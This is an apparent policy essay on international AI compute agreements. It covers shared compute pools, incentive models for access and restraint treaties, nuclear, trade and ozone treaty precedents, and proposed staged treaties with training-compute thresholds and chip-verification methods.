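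Hosting agreements give the EU's Court of Justice power over disputes. A pool shared by Canada, Japan and Germany, for example, would have no such court, so its founding treaty would have to name an arbitrator and specify when a host may interrupt other members' work. The treaty could also require every member to hold up-to-date copies of the model and of any unfinished training run. If a host seized the machines, the others would lose computing time but could continue the work elsewhere.

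### Training models or running them

The blueprint covers training and leaves each country to run the finished models itself. This makes sense for rich members, because training costs the same however many people use the model, while the cost of running it rises with use. A small country with no data centre could help pay for a model and then have nowhere to run it.

Many countries need to run a model more urgently than they need to train one, and good open models are already available. The blueprint objects that governments may stop companies from releasing the best ones. It is inconsistent about how far behind open models are, putting some at three months in one place and open models in general at more than six months in another. Either way, an open model would be good enough for most schools, hospitals and offices. Training a shared model is better seen as insurance in case companies stop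 releasing open models.

A pool for running models could start sooner and with fewer chips, as Apertus did. It would also be easier to join and leave. But it would be only as independent as its providers, and Amazon's cloud service in Switzerland is one of the providers that run Apertus.

### Whether poorer states could join later

EuroHPC has admitted countries much poorer than its founders, including Albania. The EU Grants' *List of participating countries (HE)* (2026) lists Tunisia and Ukraine as associated with Horizon Europe. Researchers in associated countries can apply for the EU's hours on newer supercomputers even if their government has not joined EuroHPC. For a poor country, association may be worth more than membership, which brings costs and a limited vote. A country without an association agreement can get hours only case by case, when the Governing Board considers it justified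 and in the EU's interest.

In the invented pool, the half-and-half rule would reduce existing members' shares when new states joined. If ten states joined without contributing anything, they would take a third of the computing time. E is a small contributor, and its share would fall from 12.5% to 5.8%, so it would have good reason to vote against admitting them.

A fixed reserve would work better. The members could set aside 5% of the time for states that cannot pay. A would then give up 1.5% of the pool and E 0.6%, however many states joined. Ten newcomers would each get the equivalent of 500 chips, which is far too little to train a leading model but enough to run open models for universities and some public services. The newcomers could also have a copy of any model trained on the pool, which would take almost nothing from the other members.

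Poorer states could realistically join as users with a guaranteed minimum and a small vote, but probably not as equal partners. The founders should put the reserve in the original agreement, because once members depend on their full shares, they are unlikely to give up part of them.

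## How limited agreements grow into general ones: incentives and precedents

The members of a computing pool have some reason to keep newcomers out, because each newcomer takes a share of the capacity. Other agreements become more valuable to their members as they grow. In a third kind, every state wants the others to join but would rather stay out itself. Which pattern a compute agreement follows depends largely on whether its members promise access or restraint, and on what they can withhold from outsiders.

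### Two invented agreements

In a hypothetical world of 30 states, some form an access club and open their data centres and chip markets to each other. Each member gives up 10 units a year and gains 2 for every other member. The first state to join loses 10. With five members already in, a sixth breaks even, and a seventh gains 2.

If all 30 states joined, each would gain 48, but the agreement may never start because no state wants to join first. A participation threshold solves this. If the agreement takes effect only once seven states ratify it, a state risks nothing by ratifying early. Once it is in effect, membership should grow without further help, since each new member gains more by joining than the previous one did and adds 2 to every existing member's gain.

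Now suppose the states agree to limit their largest training runs instead. Each member loses 10 by limiting its runs, which makes every state safer by 3, including the member itself and the outsiders.

| Members | Access club: each member's net gain | Restraint: each member's net gain | Restraint: each outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −7 | 3 |
| 4 | −4 | 2 | 12 |
| 7 | 2 | 11 | 21 |
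| 10 | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| 20 | 28 | 50 | 60 |

A member that leaves the restraint agreement saves 10 but loses the 3 that its own restraint was worth to it, so it always gains 7. In a group of 20, each member gets 50, but a state that left would get 57. Every member has the same incentive to leave, so the agreement unravels even though full membership would give each state 80.

A threshold helps much less here. The 20 members could declare that the agreement lapses if anyone leaves, but they would be unlikely to carry out the threat. The remaining 19 would still get 47 each by continuing, so they would probably sign a new agreement, even though the leaver would get 57. The threat is believable only in a group of four, because if one left, the other three would each lose 1 by continuing. Four states can therefore sustain an agreement without outside help, but their restraint produces only about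 13% of the total gain that all 30 could achieve.

To keep more states in, membership has to provide a separate benefit, worth at least 7, that outsiders cannot get. Chips are an obvious candidate. If members can buy chips worth 8 more to them than anything outsiders can obtain, a state that leaves ends up 1 worse off instead of 7 better off. The benefit also has to continue every year, because a state that received all its chips on joining could take them and leave.

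### Agreements that enforce themselves

No court or police force can make a state join a treaty or stay in one. A lasting agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members keep to it because leaving or cheating would make them worse off. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Barrett applies this idea to environmental treaties. He compares problems such as pollution to the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does best by not cooperating, although all would gain if everyone cooperated. The restraint agreement has this structure, while the access club is a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what enough others are doing.

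Barrett also explains why the 20 members' threat fails. Governments can renegotiate, and they often prefer a new deal to a punishment that hurts them too. With three or more players, this may make full cooperation impossible, even though in theory patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any bargain by threatening to punish whoever breaks it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) had reached a similar conclusion with two formal models, in which treaties achieved little when many countries shared the resource.

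Cooperation is often hardest where it would do the most good. If every number in the restraint agreement were four times as large, full membership would be worth 320 to each state instead of 80. But a state would gain 28 by leaving, so chips worth 8 would no longer keep anyone in. A limit on training that prevented a catastrophe might be worth a great deal to everyone and still be harder to sustain than a minor reporting rule.

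In Barrett's view, it is harder to stop states from staying out or leaving than to stop members from cheating, which is what negotiators tend to worry about. A state can lawfully end its obligations by withdrawing, and a penalty large enough to prevent withdrawal will also deter smaller breaches. This reasoning only partly applies to compute, because no penalty deters a training run that nobody detects.

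Governments can also achieve full participation by requiring very little of members. Barrett contrasts "narrow but deep" treaties with "broad but shallow" ones, and notes that good compliance may show only that the duties were weak. WAICO is broad but shallow, since it has 38 signatories and does not require them to share or limit compute.

Restricting trade with outsiders can make a restraint agreement more like the access club. Suppose members sell chips only to each other, and each member gains 1 for every other member. A state still does better by staying out if six others are members, but it does better by joining if eight are, so a threshold of nine members would now work.

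The restrictions must be credible, however, which is difficult because a seller that refuses to supply outsiders loses their business. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) doubts that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate in a climate treaty, and recommends separate but linked agreements on individual greenhouse gases. Governments could similarly make separate agreements on chip sales and training limits, but they would have to link the two so that a state could not take the chips and refuse the limits.

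### Building blocks or stumbling blocks

Trade economists have argued for decades about whether partial agreements help or hinder general ones. In the early 1990s Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether regional trade deals were building blocks or stumbling blocks to worldwide free trade. Regional deals can help if each new one makes it more expensive to stay out, so that outsiders ask to join. They hinder when insiders have privileges that would lose their value if everyone had them.

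Both effects are plausible for compute. When the UAE won easier access to American chips, analysts expected its neighbours to ask for the same terms. But if they all got them, the UAE would lose part of what it had gained, which was an advantage over those neighbours as a place to build data centres. While chips are scarce, a new member may also make the others wait longer for them, which could turn the invented club's gain of 2 per member into a loss.

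Baldwin (2006), in *Multilateralising Regionalism*, argues that companies can help turn limited trade deals into general ones. As firms moved stages of production abroad, their parts and products crossed many borders under different trade deals. The tangle of rules, which trade economists call a spaghetti bowl, cost these firms money and gave them a reason to lobby for one common set.

AI companies could exert the same kind of pressure, but US rules already exempt the largest American companies from much of the licensing. Separate rules are a greater burden on local competitors in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which have less influence in Washington. Nvidia is more likely to advocate common terms because it wants to sell to everyone.

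### Nuclear inspections: from American to international

The history of nuclear energy is the closest parallel to the present chip deals. After President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training under separate agreements with friendly governments. By the late 1950s it had 42 such agreements with 40 countries. These countries promised to use what they received for peaceful purposes, and American inspectors could check that they did.

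The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. It was meant to supply nuclear material and apply safeguards, the inspections and accounting that show whether the material has stayed in peaceful use. According to Fischer, a former senior official of the agency, for several years it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". The United States or Euratom, the European Community's atomic body, checked most of the material moving between countries, and nobody checked the rest.

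Separate deals helped weaken the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1958 the United States agreed to let Euratom, the European atomic energy community, inspect American-supplied material in Euratom's member states. *History of the IAEA* describes how the agency's American head, Sterling Cole, protested to Eisenhower without success. The US government cared more about tying West Germany into a stable Western Europe. The deal kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978 and left the Soviet Union, which most wanted West Germany inspected, with no reason to support the agency.

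In a 1959 report attached to the *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission acknowledged concern that bilateral agreements undercut the IAEA, but expected no major change soon. A few years later, a congressional committee had to decide between bilateral agreements and the IAEA. In the hearing record *International Atomic Energy Agency*, the committee noted that American officials were discussing another bilateral agreement, with India, although the government's own advisers had recommended more support for the agency.

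Japan, a customer, made the first move in September 1958 by offering to let the IAEA take over the inspections required by its agreement with the United States. Canada then supplied uranium for a Japanese research reactor through the agency, partly to give the inspectors work. In January 1959 the agency's board voted 16 to 2 to approve rules for that one reactor.

The suppliers also had to agree among themselves, because uranium was in surplus worldwide and a buyer that disliked one seller's conditions could go to another. According to the summary of the *Five-Power Discussions* (1959), officials from Australia, Canada, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States met in London in early 1959 to discuss common safeguards. The main Western producers, except France, were willing to keep to a common policy if all the others did, according to the American report from that year. This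 was an informal participation threshold, although France's absence shows how easily one seller could obstruct it.

The IAEA's first general inspection rules, in 1961, covered only reactors of up to 100 megawatts of heat. The agency had to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit, and a government could reject any inspector. India led the opposition, with Soviet support. Many governments also disliked the idea of having strangers in their most advanced laboratories. Fischer recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that a clause allowing a state to volunteer its own plants for inspection had seemed pointless in 1956: "What nation in its right mind would inflict safeguards upon itself?" That clause later became the basis for inspections in most of the world.

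In June 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly began to support safeguards. Relations with the United States had improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union regretted helping China towards a bomb. Fischer thinks its main motive was concern about West Germany's nuclear industry. Three months later the United States, Japan and the IAEA signed an agreement that put all American-supplied plants and fuel in Japan, including two large reactors, under international inspection.

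The United States then decided to insist on IAEA inspection in new and amended agreements, except those with Euratom. Every partner except Japan objected at first, because they knew the American inspectors and feared that the agency might send nationals of a hostile country. The Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme on foreign policy, describes a debate in Washington over whether to coerce or persuade partners, and says persuasion generally prevailed. Fischer's account suggests that persuasion worked because many agreements were due for amendment and partners still needed American supplies.

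By mid-1970 the IAEA's board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 78 research and power reactors and four other plants. The checks still applied mainly to particular plants and shipments. India could therefore run some plants under inspection and produce the plutonium for its 1974 test in others, as *IAEA and International Safeguards* explains. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in March 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of virtually all their nuclear material, but India did not join.

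The treaty also had to accommodate powerful holdouts. Japan and the Euratom members without nuclear weapons refused to ratify it until they knew what inspectors would be allowed to do. Euratom got an arrangement in which its own inspectors worked alongside the IAEA's, and Japan got the prospect of nearly the same treatment. The IAEA's negotiators justified these terms on technical grounds, which Fischer calls "a convenient fiction". Both agreements took effect in 1977, nearly 20 years after Japan's first offer.

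Verification moved from bilateral to international control, while supply remained largely bilateral. The United States had offered the IAEA about 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 to distribute, more than 17 times what it had shipped abroad for peaceful uses by mid-1959. But few states wanted to get fuel through the agency when they could get it directly. This precedent therefore supports a transfer of verification, and with it some restraint, much better than it supports a common system of access.

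### Information technology: tariff cuts for everyone

In December 1996, at a World Trade Organization (WTO) meeting in Singapore, 29 participants agreed to abolish tariffs on computers, semiconductors, telephone equipment and related goods. These participants already accounted for well over 80% of world trade in these products, according to the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996), but they would go ahead only if participants representing about 90% had accepted the agreement by 1 April 1997.

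The threshold measured trade because a WTO member generally has to offer the same tariff to all other members, so the cuts also benefited countries that had promised nothing. Such a country could export computers to Japan duty-free and still tax Japanese computers. Once participants accounted for 90% of the trade, these free riders could account for at most 10%, which the participants judged acceptable.

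The WTO's *Agreement on the Implementation of the Ministerial Declaration* (1997) reports that they met the deadline with tariff schedules covering more than 92% of trade. Tariffs then fell in four equal steps between July 1997 and January 2000, so a 12% tariff would normally have gone to 9%, 6%, 3% and then zero. The Irish government described the agreement to parliament as "driven by industry itself" (Oireachtas, 1997), which fits Baldwin's theory that firms with international supply chains push for common rules.

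Governments that resisted mostly stayed out. The original participants did not include China or any country from Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Some governments joined later, and developing countries received extra time for certain products. The WTO counted 70 participants by 2008, with about 97% of the trade. The WTO's *Information Technology Agreement* gives a later total of 82 and the same 97%, so the last dozen added hardly any trade. For them, joining was mainly a decision about their own import taxes, since they already had duty-free access to the others' markets.

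The agreement already covers much of the hardware used for AI, including integrated circuits and many of the machines that make them. But it limits what governments may charge on imports, while a compute access treaty would have to limit which exports they may block. The tariff agreement is much weaker evidence that governments would accept that. Its method would be even harder to extend to limits on AI training. When outsiders benefited from the tariff cuts without joining, participants lost some tariff revenue and bargaining power, but an outsider that ignored a training limit could undo much of what the limit was meant to achieve.

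### Ozone: restricting trade with outsiders

*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is a restraint agreement. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The limits could start in January 1989 if at least 11 ratifications covered two thirds of world consumption of these chemicals. Neither a few large consumers nor many small ones could therefore bring the treaty into force alone.

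Members then had to stop trading in the chemicals with states outside the treaty. The original text, printed in East Germany's Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), gave them one year from the treaty's start to ban imports. An export ban on the main chemicals followed in 1993. Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals. Even without signing, a state could escape the trade bans by proving that it complied fully with the limits.

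Barrett explains that the threat to ban trade with outsiders was believable because a ban protected the members' own industries as well as the treaty. If members cut production while outsiders did not, factories and sales would move abroad, and the members would lose business without saving the ozone layer. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other parties implied that they would restrict trade, and Barrett judges that this worked. Each new member then left outsiders with fewer trading partners, as in the access club.

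Poorer countries had reason to object, since they had caused little of the damage and also wanted refrigerators. The treaty let developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person delay the main limits by ten years. The delay did not persuade China and India, which joined only after the parties agreed in London in 1990 to create a fund. In UNEP's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the relevant article was headed "Technical assistance".

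The fund pays the agreed extra costs of compliance, and richer members contribute according to the scale the UN uses for its budget. If a vote is needed, a proposal needs two thirds of the vote overall and a majority within both the richer and the poorer group, so neither group can impose its terms. A developing country that cannot meet its limits because it has not received promised help may report this, and the parties then suspend action against it until they have considered the case.

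Barrett thinks the money mostly shifted the problem to getting rich countries to pay. The payments also made the trade bans fairer. Without the payments, members would have threatened poor states for failing to bear a cost they could hardly afford.

The Montreal Protocol took effect 15 months after governments signed it in 1987 and reached universal membership in 2009. Its limits also became stricter. Richer members had to end almost all consumption of the main CFCs by 1996, and the last allowance for producing them to meet poorer members' basic needs expired in 2010.

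### How well the precedents fit compute

All three agreements covered things that changed slowly compared with AI. If the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing at Stanford HAI's rate of 3.3 times a year, it would grow substantially during a delay as long as any of the earlier ones.

| Step in an earlier agreement | Time taken | Growth in AI computing power over the same time |
|---|---|---|
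| Technology tariffs: declaration to reaching the threshold | 3½ months | 1.4 times |
| Ozone: signature to taking effect | 15½ months | 4.7 times |
| Nuclear: Japan's offer to the transfer of inspections | 5 years | 390 times |

An inspection system that covered only the chips in existence when talks began would cover about 0.25% of the total after five years. A fixed list of products would also go out of date. The Information Technology Agreement provided for regular reviews, but changes required consensus, and its members did not conclude an expansion until December 2015, 19 years after the original declaration. A compute treaty would need to define chips by performance and let a technical body update the definition without a new negotiation.

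The rapid ageing of chips also helps restraint agreements. Unlike a nuclear reactor, which can be used for decades, a data centre needs new chips every few years to stay competitive. Members of an agreement could therefore keep withholding something valuable from a state that left. They would have less leverage over a state that already had enough chips for the dangerous activity in question or could make its own. The United States largely has that ability and China is building it, so the promise of chips is least useful for restraining these two countries, whose restraint is the most important.

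Companies can rent chips abroad, so a compute treaty that copied the ozone treaty's trade bans would have to cover cloud services as well as chip shipments, as the American remote-access rule does. But the argument about factories moving abroad applies strongly to AI developers, who could take their largest training runs and their spending to countries outside the treaty. Members would therefore have a commercial reason to deny those countries chips and computing time, which would make the threat to do so more credible.

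Private companies hold most of the world's AI chips. Governments could in principle still enforce limits on these companies through national law, as they did with chemical firms under the ozone agreement, and far fewer companies train the largest AI models than once used CFCs. A commitment to share access would be harder to meet. To supply 5% of the computing time sold from its territory, a government would have to buy it from companies such as Amazon or compel them to provide it. The tariff agreement avoided this kind of problem because governments gave up only their own import taxes and companies chose what to sell.

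Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip but cannot join most treaties. The WTO's Information Technology Agreement admitted it as a "separate customs territory", along with Hong Kong, and a compute agreement within the WTO could do the same. Outside the WTO, a compute treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol, which exempts non-members that follow its rules from its trade restrictions. This might let Taiwan keep trading with members without joining.

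The hardest condition to reproduce is the central supplier's interest in a wider agreement. In 1959 uranium was plentiful, and the United States would have lost customers to other sellers unless they applied the same conditions. AI chips are scarce, and buyers have few alternatives to American ones, so the United States gains from bargaining with each partner alone. If it could obtain concessions worth 3 units from each of ten partners separately, but only 2 from each under common terms, it would give up 10 units by joining a general agreement. It would want something worth more than that in return, which the partners have not offered.

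If China began to export large numbers of good chips, buyers could press the United States and China for easier terms by threatening to buy from the other. Both suppliers might then prefer to agree on common conditions rather than compete to relax them. Washington might also respond by offering easier bilateral deals, as it did for Euratom when it wanted to strengthen Western Europe. The nuclear precedent gives some support to both possibilities.

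Transferring inspections to a joint body would require less of the supplier. The United States could continue to decide who gets chips while the joint body verified how buyers used them. Japan volunteered for this kind of inspection in 1958, and the UAE has already offered Pax Silica a platform based on G42's monitoring system. Other buyers might resist, as America's nuclear partners did, if the inspectors could come from rival states. But they depend on American chips, and Washington could make joint inspection a condition of the next licence, as it once did when renewing its nuclear agreements.

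## Proposed stages towards a global compute treaty

Joint inspection of licensed chips would be one early step towards a compute treaty. Researchers have drafted plans for what could follow, and they disagree mostly about who should go first. One plan starts with the United States and its allies, and another with the United States and China. Under a third, states would promise now to halt a training project if audits later found the risk unacceptable. All three are mainly about restraint, with access as a reward for joining or something outsiders lose.

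### Allies first

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions, each of which supports the next. The plan begins with domestic regulation that would require developers to notify their government before any training run above 10^26 FLOP. This threshold would rise over time so that it applied to only a few of the largest systems.

These domestic rules would tighten in phases. Companies that at first only had to give notification would later have to assess risks and perhaps get official approval. They would also have to protect their models better. When Belfield wrote, none met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company can probably keep out criminal gangs. Auditors would get anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. Regulators could eventually block the release of a model that failed independent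 tests.

An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would then harmonise and monitor the national rules. It would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes would evaluate the leading models, governments would agree on safeguards at international summits, and the agency would begin to check compliance and try out data centre inspections. It would also promote research, access and benefit sharing.

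The next stage would be a Secure Chips Agreement, Belfield's counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only states whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Members would first give each chip a unique number and enter it in a register. Later they would record every change of owner, carry out random audits and build security features into the chips.

Finally, the United States and its allies would run the largest training projects with private companies. They would start with a pilot, expand it if it worked, absorb the remaining projects and only then negotiate with adversaries. Belfield proposes joint projects partly because of cost. If past trends continued, the leading training run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29 FLOP and use 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the whole planned campus in Abu Dhabi.

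A non-member would keep the chips it already had but could not import new ones. If members also restricted its access to cloud services, within a few years it could not train a leading model or run one for millions of users.

This plan would bind sellers as well as buyers, because American developers would face the same domestic rules as everyone else. That would be a large improvement on the current chip deals, but the plan has less American regulation to build on than it did in 2024. Belfield could then cite an executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs. The Trump administration revoked that order in January 2025, as Ansari notes. Pax Silica could perhaps serve as the allied stage, but its members have not promised any rules on training.

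The plan also leaves agreement with adversaries until last. By then China, which is building its own chip industry, might have less need for what members could offer. Belfield accepts that the whole structure could take years or decades, but expects each institution to create pressure to close loopholes and stop free riders.

### Great powers first

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement that would begin with the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. The agreement is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for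 decades.

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unregulated. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and keep running existing models. The parties would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier.

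The limit of 16 chips would affect even states with very little computing power. If China gave WAICO 1% of its compute, each of the other members would get about 460 H100-equivalents, 29 times the limit, and would have to accept inspectors to use them.

Scher and colleagues think neither the United States nor China could achieve much alone. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If only these two countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two would therefore have to bring in almost every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and threatening sanctions.

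Non-members would lose much more than under Belfield's plan. The parties would deny them AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If any state, member or not, still tried to build superintelligence, the others could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them.

An appendix describes six stages by which states might get there. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

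1. **Building trust.** The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, health services or elections. Both countries start tracking chips, publish limited figures and fund research on verification.
2. **Exchanging information.** Officials set up secure communication channels. Each year the two governments confidentially disclose their most important AI systems, the hardware behind them, and the location and capacity of their data centres. They announce major training runs in advance. Other states can make similar disclosures on standard forms, and states begin to pool resources so that countries without their own AI programmes can benefit.
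3. **Negotiating limits.** The two governments lead talks on the training ban, chip tracking and research restrictions. They test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. **Putting the agreement into effect.** The full set of limits and inspections begins.
5. **Using the pause.** Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, and governments prepare for its effects on jobs, security and the distribution of power.
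6. **Careful development.** States apply the solutions and proceed together.

The agreement widens mainly in the second stage, when two countries' reporting forms become a template for others. An India-US text similarly became a statement by 35 governments, though here states would report facts rather than endorse aims. The pooled resources are the only form of access in the six stages, and Scher and colleagues do not specify how much would be pooled.

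The second stage is also risky because, if the process then stalls, a government that had disclosed its data centres would have given its rival a list of targets. The attacks on Gulf data centres in 2026 show that this danger is real. Governments might start by disclosing large civilian sites, which are hard to hide anyway.

Wider membership would not give every state an equal say. An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, could amend the agreement by consensus for every party. Other members could suggest amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. Giving the Council this power would help the rules keep up with the technology, but most states would have to accept future limits that they had no vote on.

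### Agreeing to stop if the risk is too high

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would set a compute threshold rather than impose an immediate ban. Above the threshold, a developer would have to accept audits of its model, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

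Governments may find such a promise easier to make because they can hope they will never have to carry it out. A state that thinks AI is fairly safe would expect the audits to confirm this, and a more worried state would expect them to stop dangerous projects, so both could sign the same text. Their disagreement would return when an audit produced unclear results.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are likely to give unclear results. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are immature and that small changes in a question's wording can change the outcome. They quote the British institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. For instance, a model that answers difficult biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

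The treaty would therefore have to settle who carries the burden of proof. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted an earlier treaty, want developers to produce positive evidence of safety. An inconclusive test would then stop the project, whereas it would let the project continue if the institutes had to prove danger. Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI risk, recommends designing tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts with AI help could make a biological weapon.

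The network also lacked a crucial member, China, when Belfield listed its participants in 2024. They included the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, while China had only promised to set up an institute. It is hard to imagine China letting a group of mostly American allies halt a Chinese training run, or the United States letting a group of mostly Chinese allies halt an American one.

### Where to set the threshold

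The proposals differ widely in how much computing they would allow. The lowest threshold that Scholefield and colleagues found is 10^21 FLOP, in a treaty that Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023. Its members would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. By Belfield's figures, GPT-2, a 2019 model, took twice that much computing, so the draft is now mostly of historical interest. But later authors kept its method of setting a compute limit and revising it regularly.

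Scholefield and colleagues also describe a plan by Tolga Bilge that would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it entirely above 2.5 × 10^25. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for regulation, and the campaign group PauseAI suggested 10^25.

An H100 working at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10^15. At that rate, they need about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. The table repeats the calculation for larger clusters.

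| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil: regulation begins | 2 days | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues: monitoring begins | 18 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^23 | Bilge: joint laboratory only | 6 months | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues: ban; Trager and colleagues: regulation begins | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days |
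| 10^25 | EU AI Act and PauseAI: regulation begins | 50 years | 9½ months | 29 days |
| 10^26 | Belfield: regulation begins | 500 years | 8 years | 9½ months |

The 16-chip limit fits the 10^24 ban well because a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring would need five years to break the ban, and its owner would probably give up or get caught first. But the same group could pass the 10^22 threshold in under three weeks, so the approval requirement for medium-sized runs would depend much more on owners' honesty.

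The ban would also be far stricter now than when Scher and colleagues proposed it. They noted in 2025 that good models such as DeepSeek-R1 had used only about four times the limit. GPT-6 Astra used about 940 times the limit. Companies could keep running models like Astra but could not train a successor at anything near that scale.

Authors also disagree about whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Belfield's would rise as training runs grow, because it is meant to catch only the few largest systems. Scher and colleagues worry about what a model can do, so their threshold would need to fall as algorithms improve. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 4 × 10^22 in three years, and the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below a single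 chip to offer the same protection.

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as computing, mainly because inspectors would otherwise eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which they doubt is practical and consider wrong. Research is much harder to observe than a data centre, so they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence about the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. Many governments and scientists who would accept a limit on computing would probably oppose this.

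### What inspectors would need to check

Verification would begin with a register of who owns which chips. States would then declare where the chips are, and inspectors would visit those sites to compare the machines with the register. The hardest thing to verify would be how the chips are used, because the same chip can run a model that answers customers' questions and later train a forbidden one.

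Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the methods in eight proposals. They divided the work into three tasks: checking that declared sites follow the rules, tracking newly made chips, and finding undeclared sites. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Two of the eight, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Aguirre, list no method for finding undeclared sites.

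Koopmanschap and Barten also expect enforcement to fail first at hidden sites, because a small undeclared site looks like any other building. By contrast, inspectors can switch off a declared site if they cannot establish what it is being used for, and new chips come from so few factories that a treaty body could track them or, in the worst case, stop production.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. According to the table above, a cluster just below that size could break the 10^24 ban in about three days, and one a tenth as large could do it in a month. Sixteen H100s need only about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home car chargers.

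Sales records help to find the owners of chips, but not always the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them and attributed 1.1 million more to China. The other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15% of all the chips, although it was not meant to cover small sites. Smugglers have brought enough chips into China for hundreds of clusters of 1,000 chips each.

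If a treaty body could track all new chips, it would only have to search for old ones when a state joined. The longer governments wait to start a register, the larger the untracked stock will be. The old chips would become a smaller share of the world's computing power as new ones arrived, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

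Ansari rates the readiness of 20 technical methods. Several of those that suit the early stages already exist.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chip-hours a customer has used | Usable now, but separately for each company |
| Monitoring of electricity use | That a large computing site is running | Usable now for rough detection |
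| Software that classifies the work chips are doing | Whether a customer is training an AI model | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research and development |

The classification software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Ansari cautions that nobody has tested it systematically against operators who disguise their work. Electricity use cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms. A customer can also avoid billing checks by dividing a job among several cloud companies.

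These methods would be adequate for exchanging information in the first two stages, when a state could leave or refuse to answer without breaking a legal duty. A ban needs better evidence. Meters might take up less than 1% of an H100's circuitry, but Ansari cites estimates by Aarne and colleagues that total five and a half to eight years for developing and widely installing them. Chip production could spread to more countries in that time, making any such system harder to impose.

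States would not have to wait that long if they accepted more intrusive inspections, which do not depend on a new invention. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first, then replacing some of that access with built-in devices. The two countries could test this at a few sites during the third stage, although it would be expensive and companies would fear for their trade secrets.

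### How an agreement could end

A treaty that limits training would need rules for loosening the limit as well as for withdrawing. Finke examined earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for when the whole treaty should end. They mostly cover early withdrawal by individual states.

Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use the period to work out the conditions for raising the limit. Governments would therefore not need to agree at the outset on what would make advanced AI safe. With any fixed end date, however, companies could prepare to race as it approached, and lobbyists would know exactly when to apply pressure.

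A panel of experts could decide instead. But governments might not accept its judgement, because they may weigh unemployment against extinction differently or be more or less cautious than the panel. Finke suggests that the panel could answer narrower technical questions that governments had chosen in advance.

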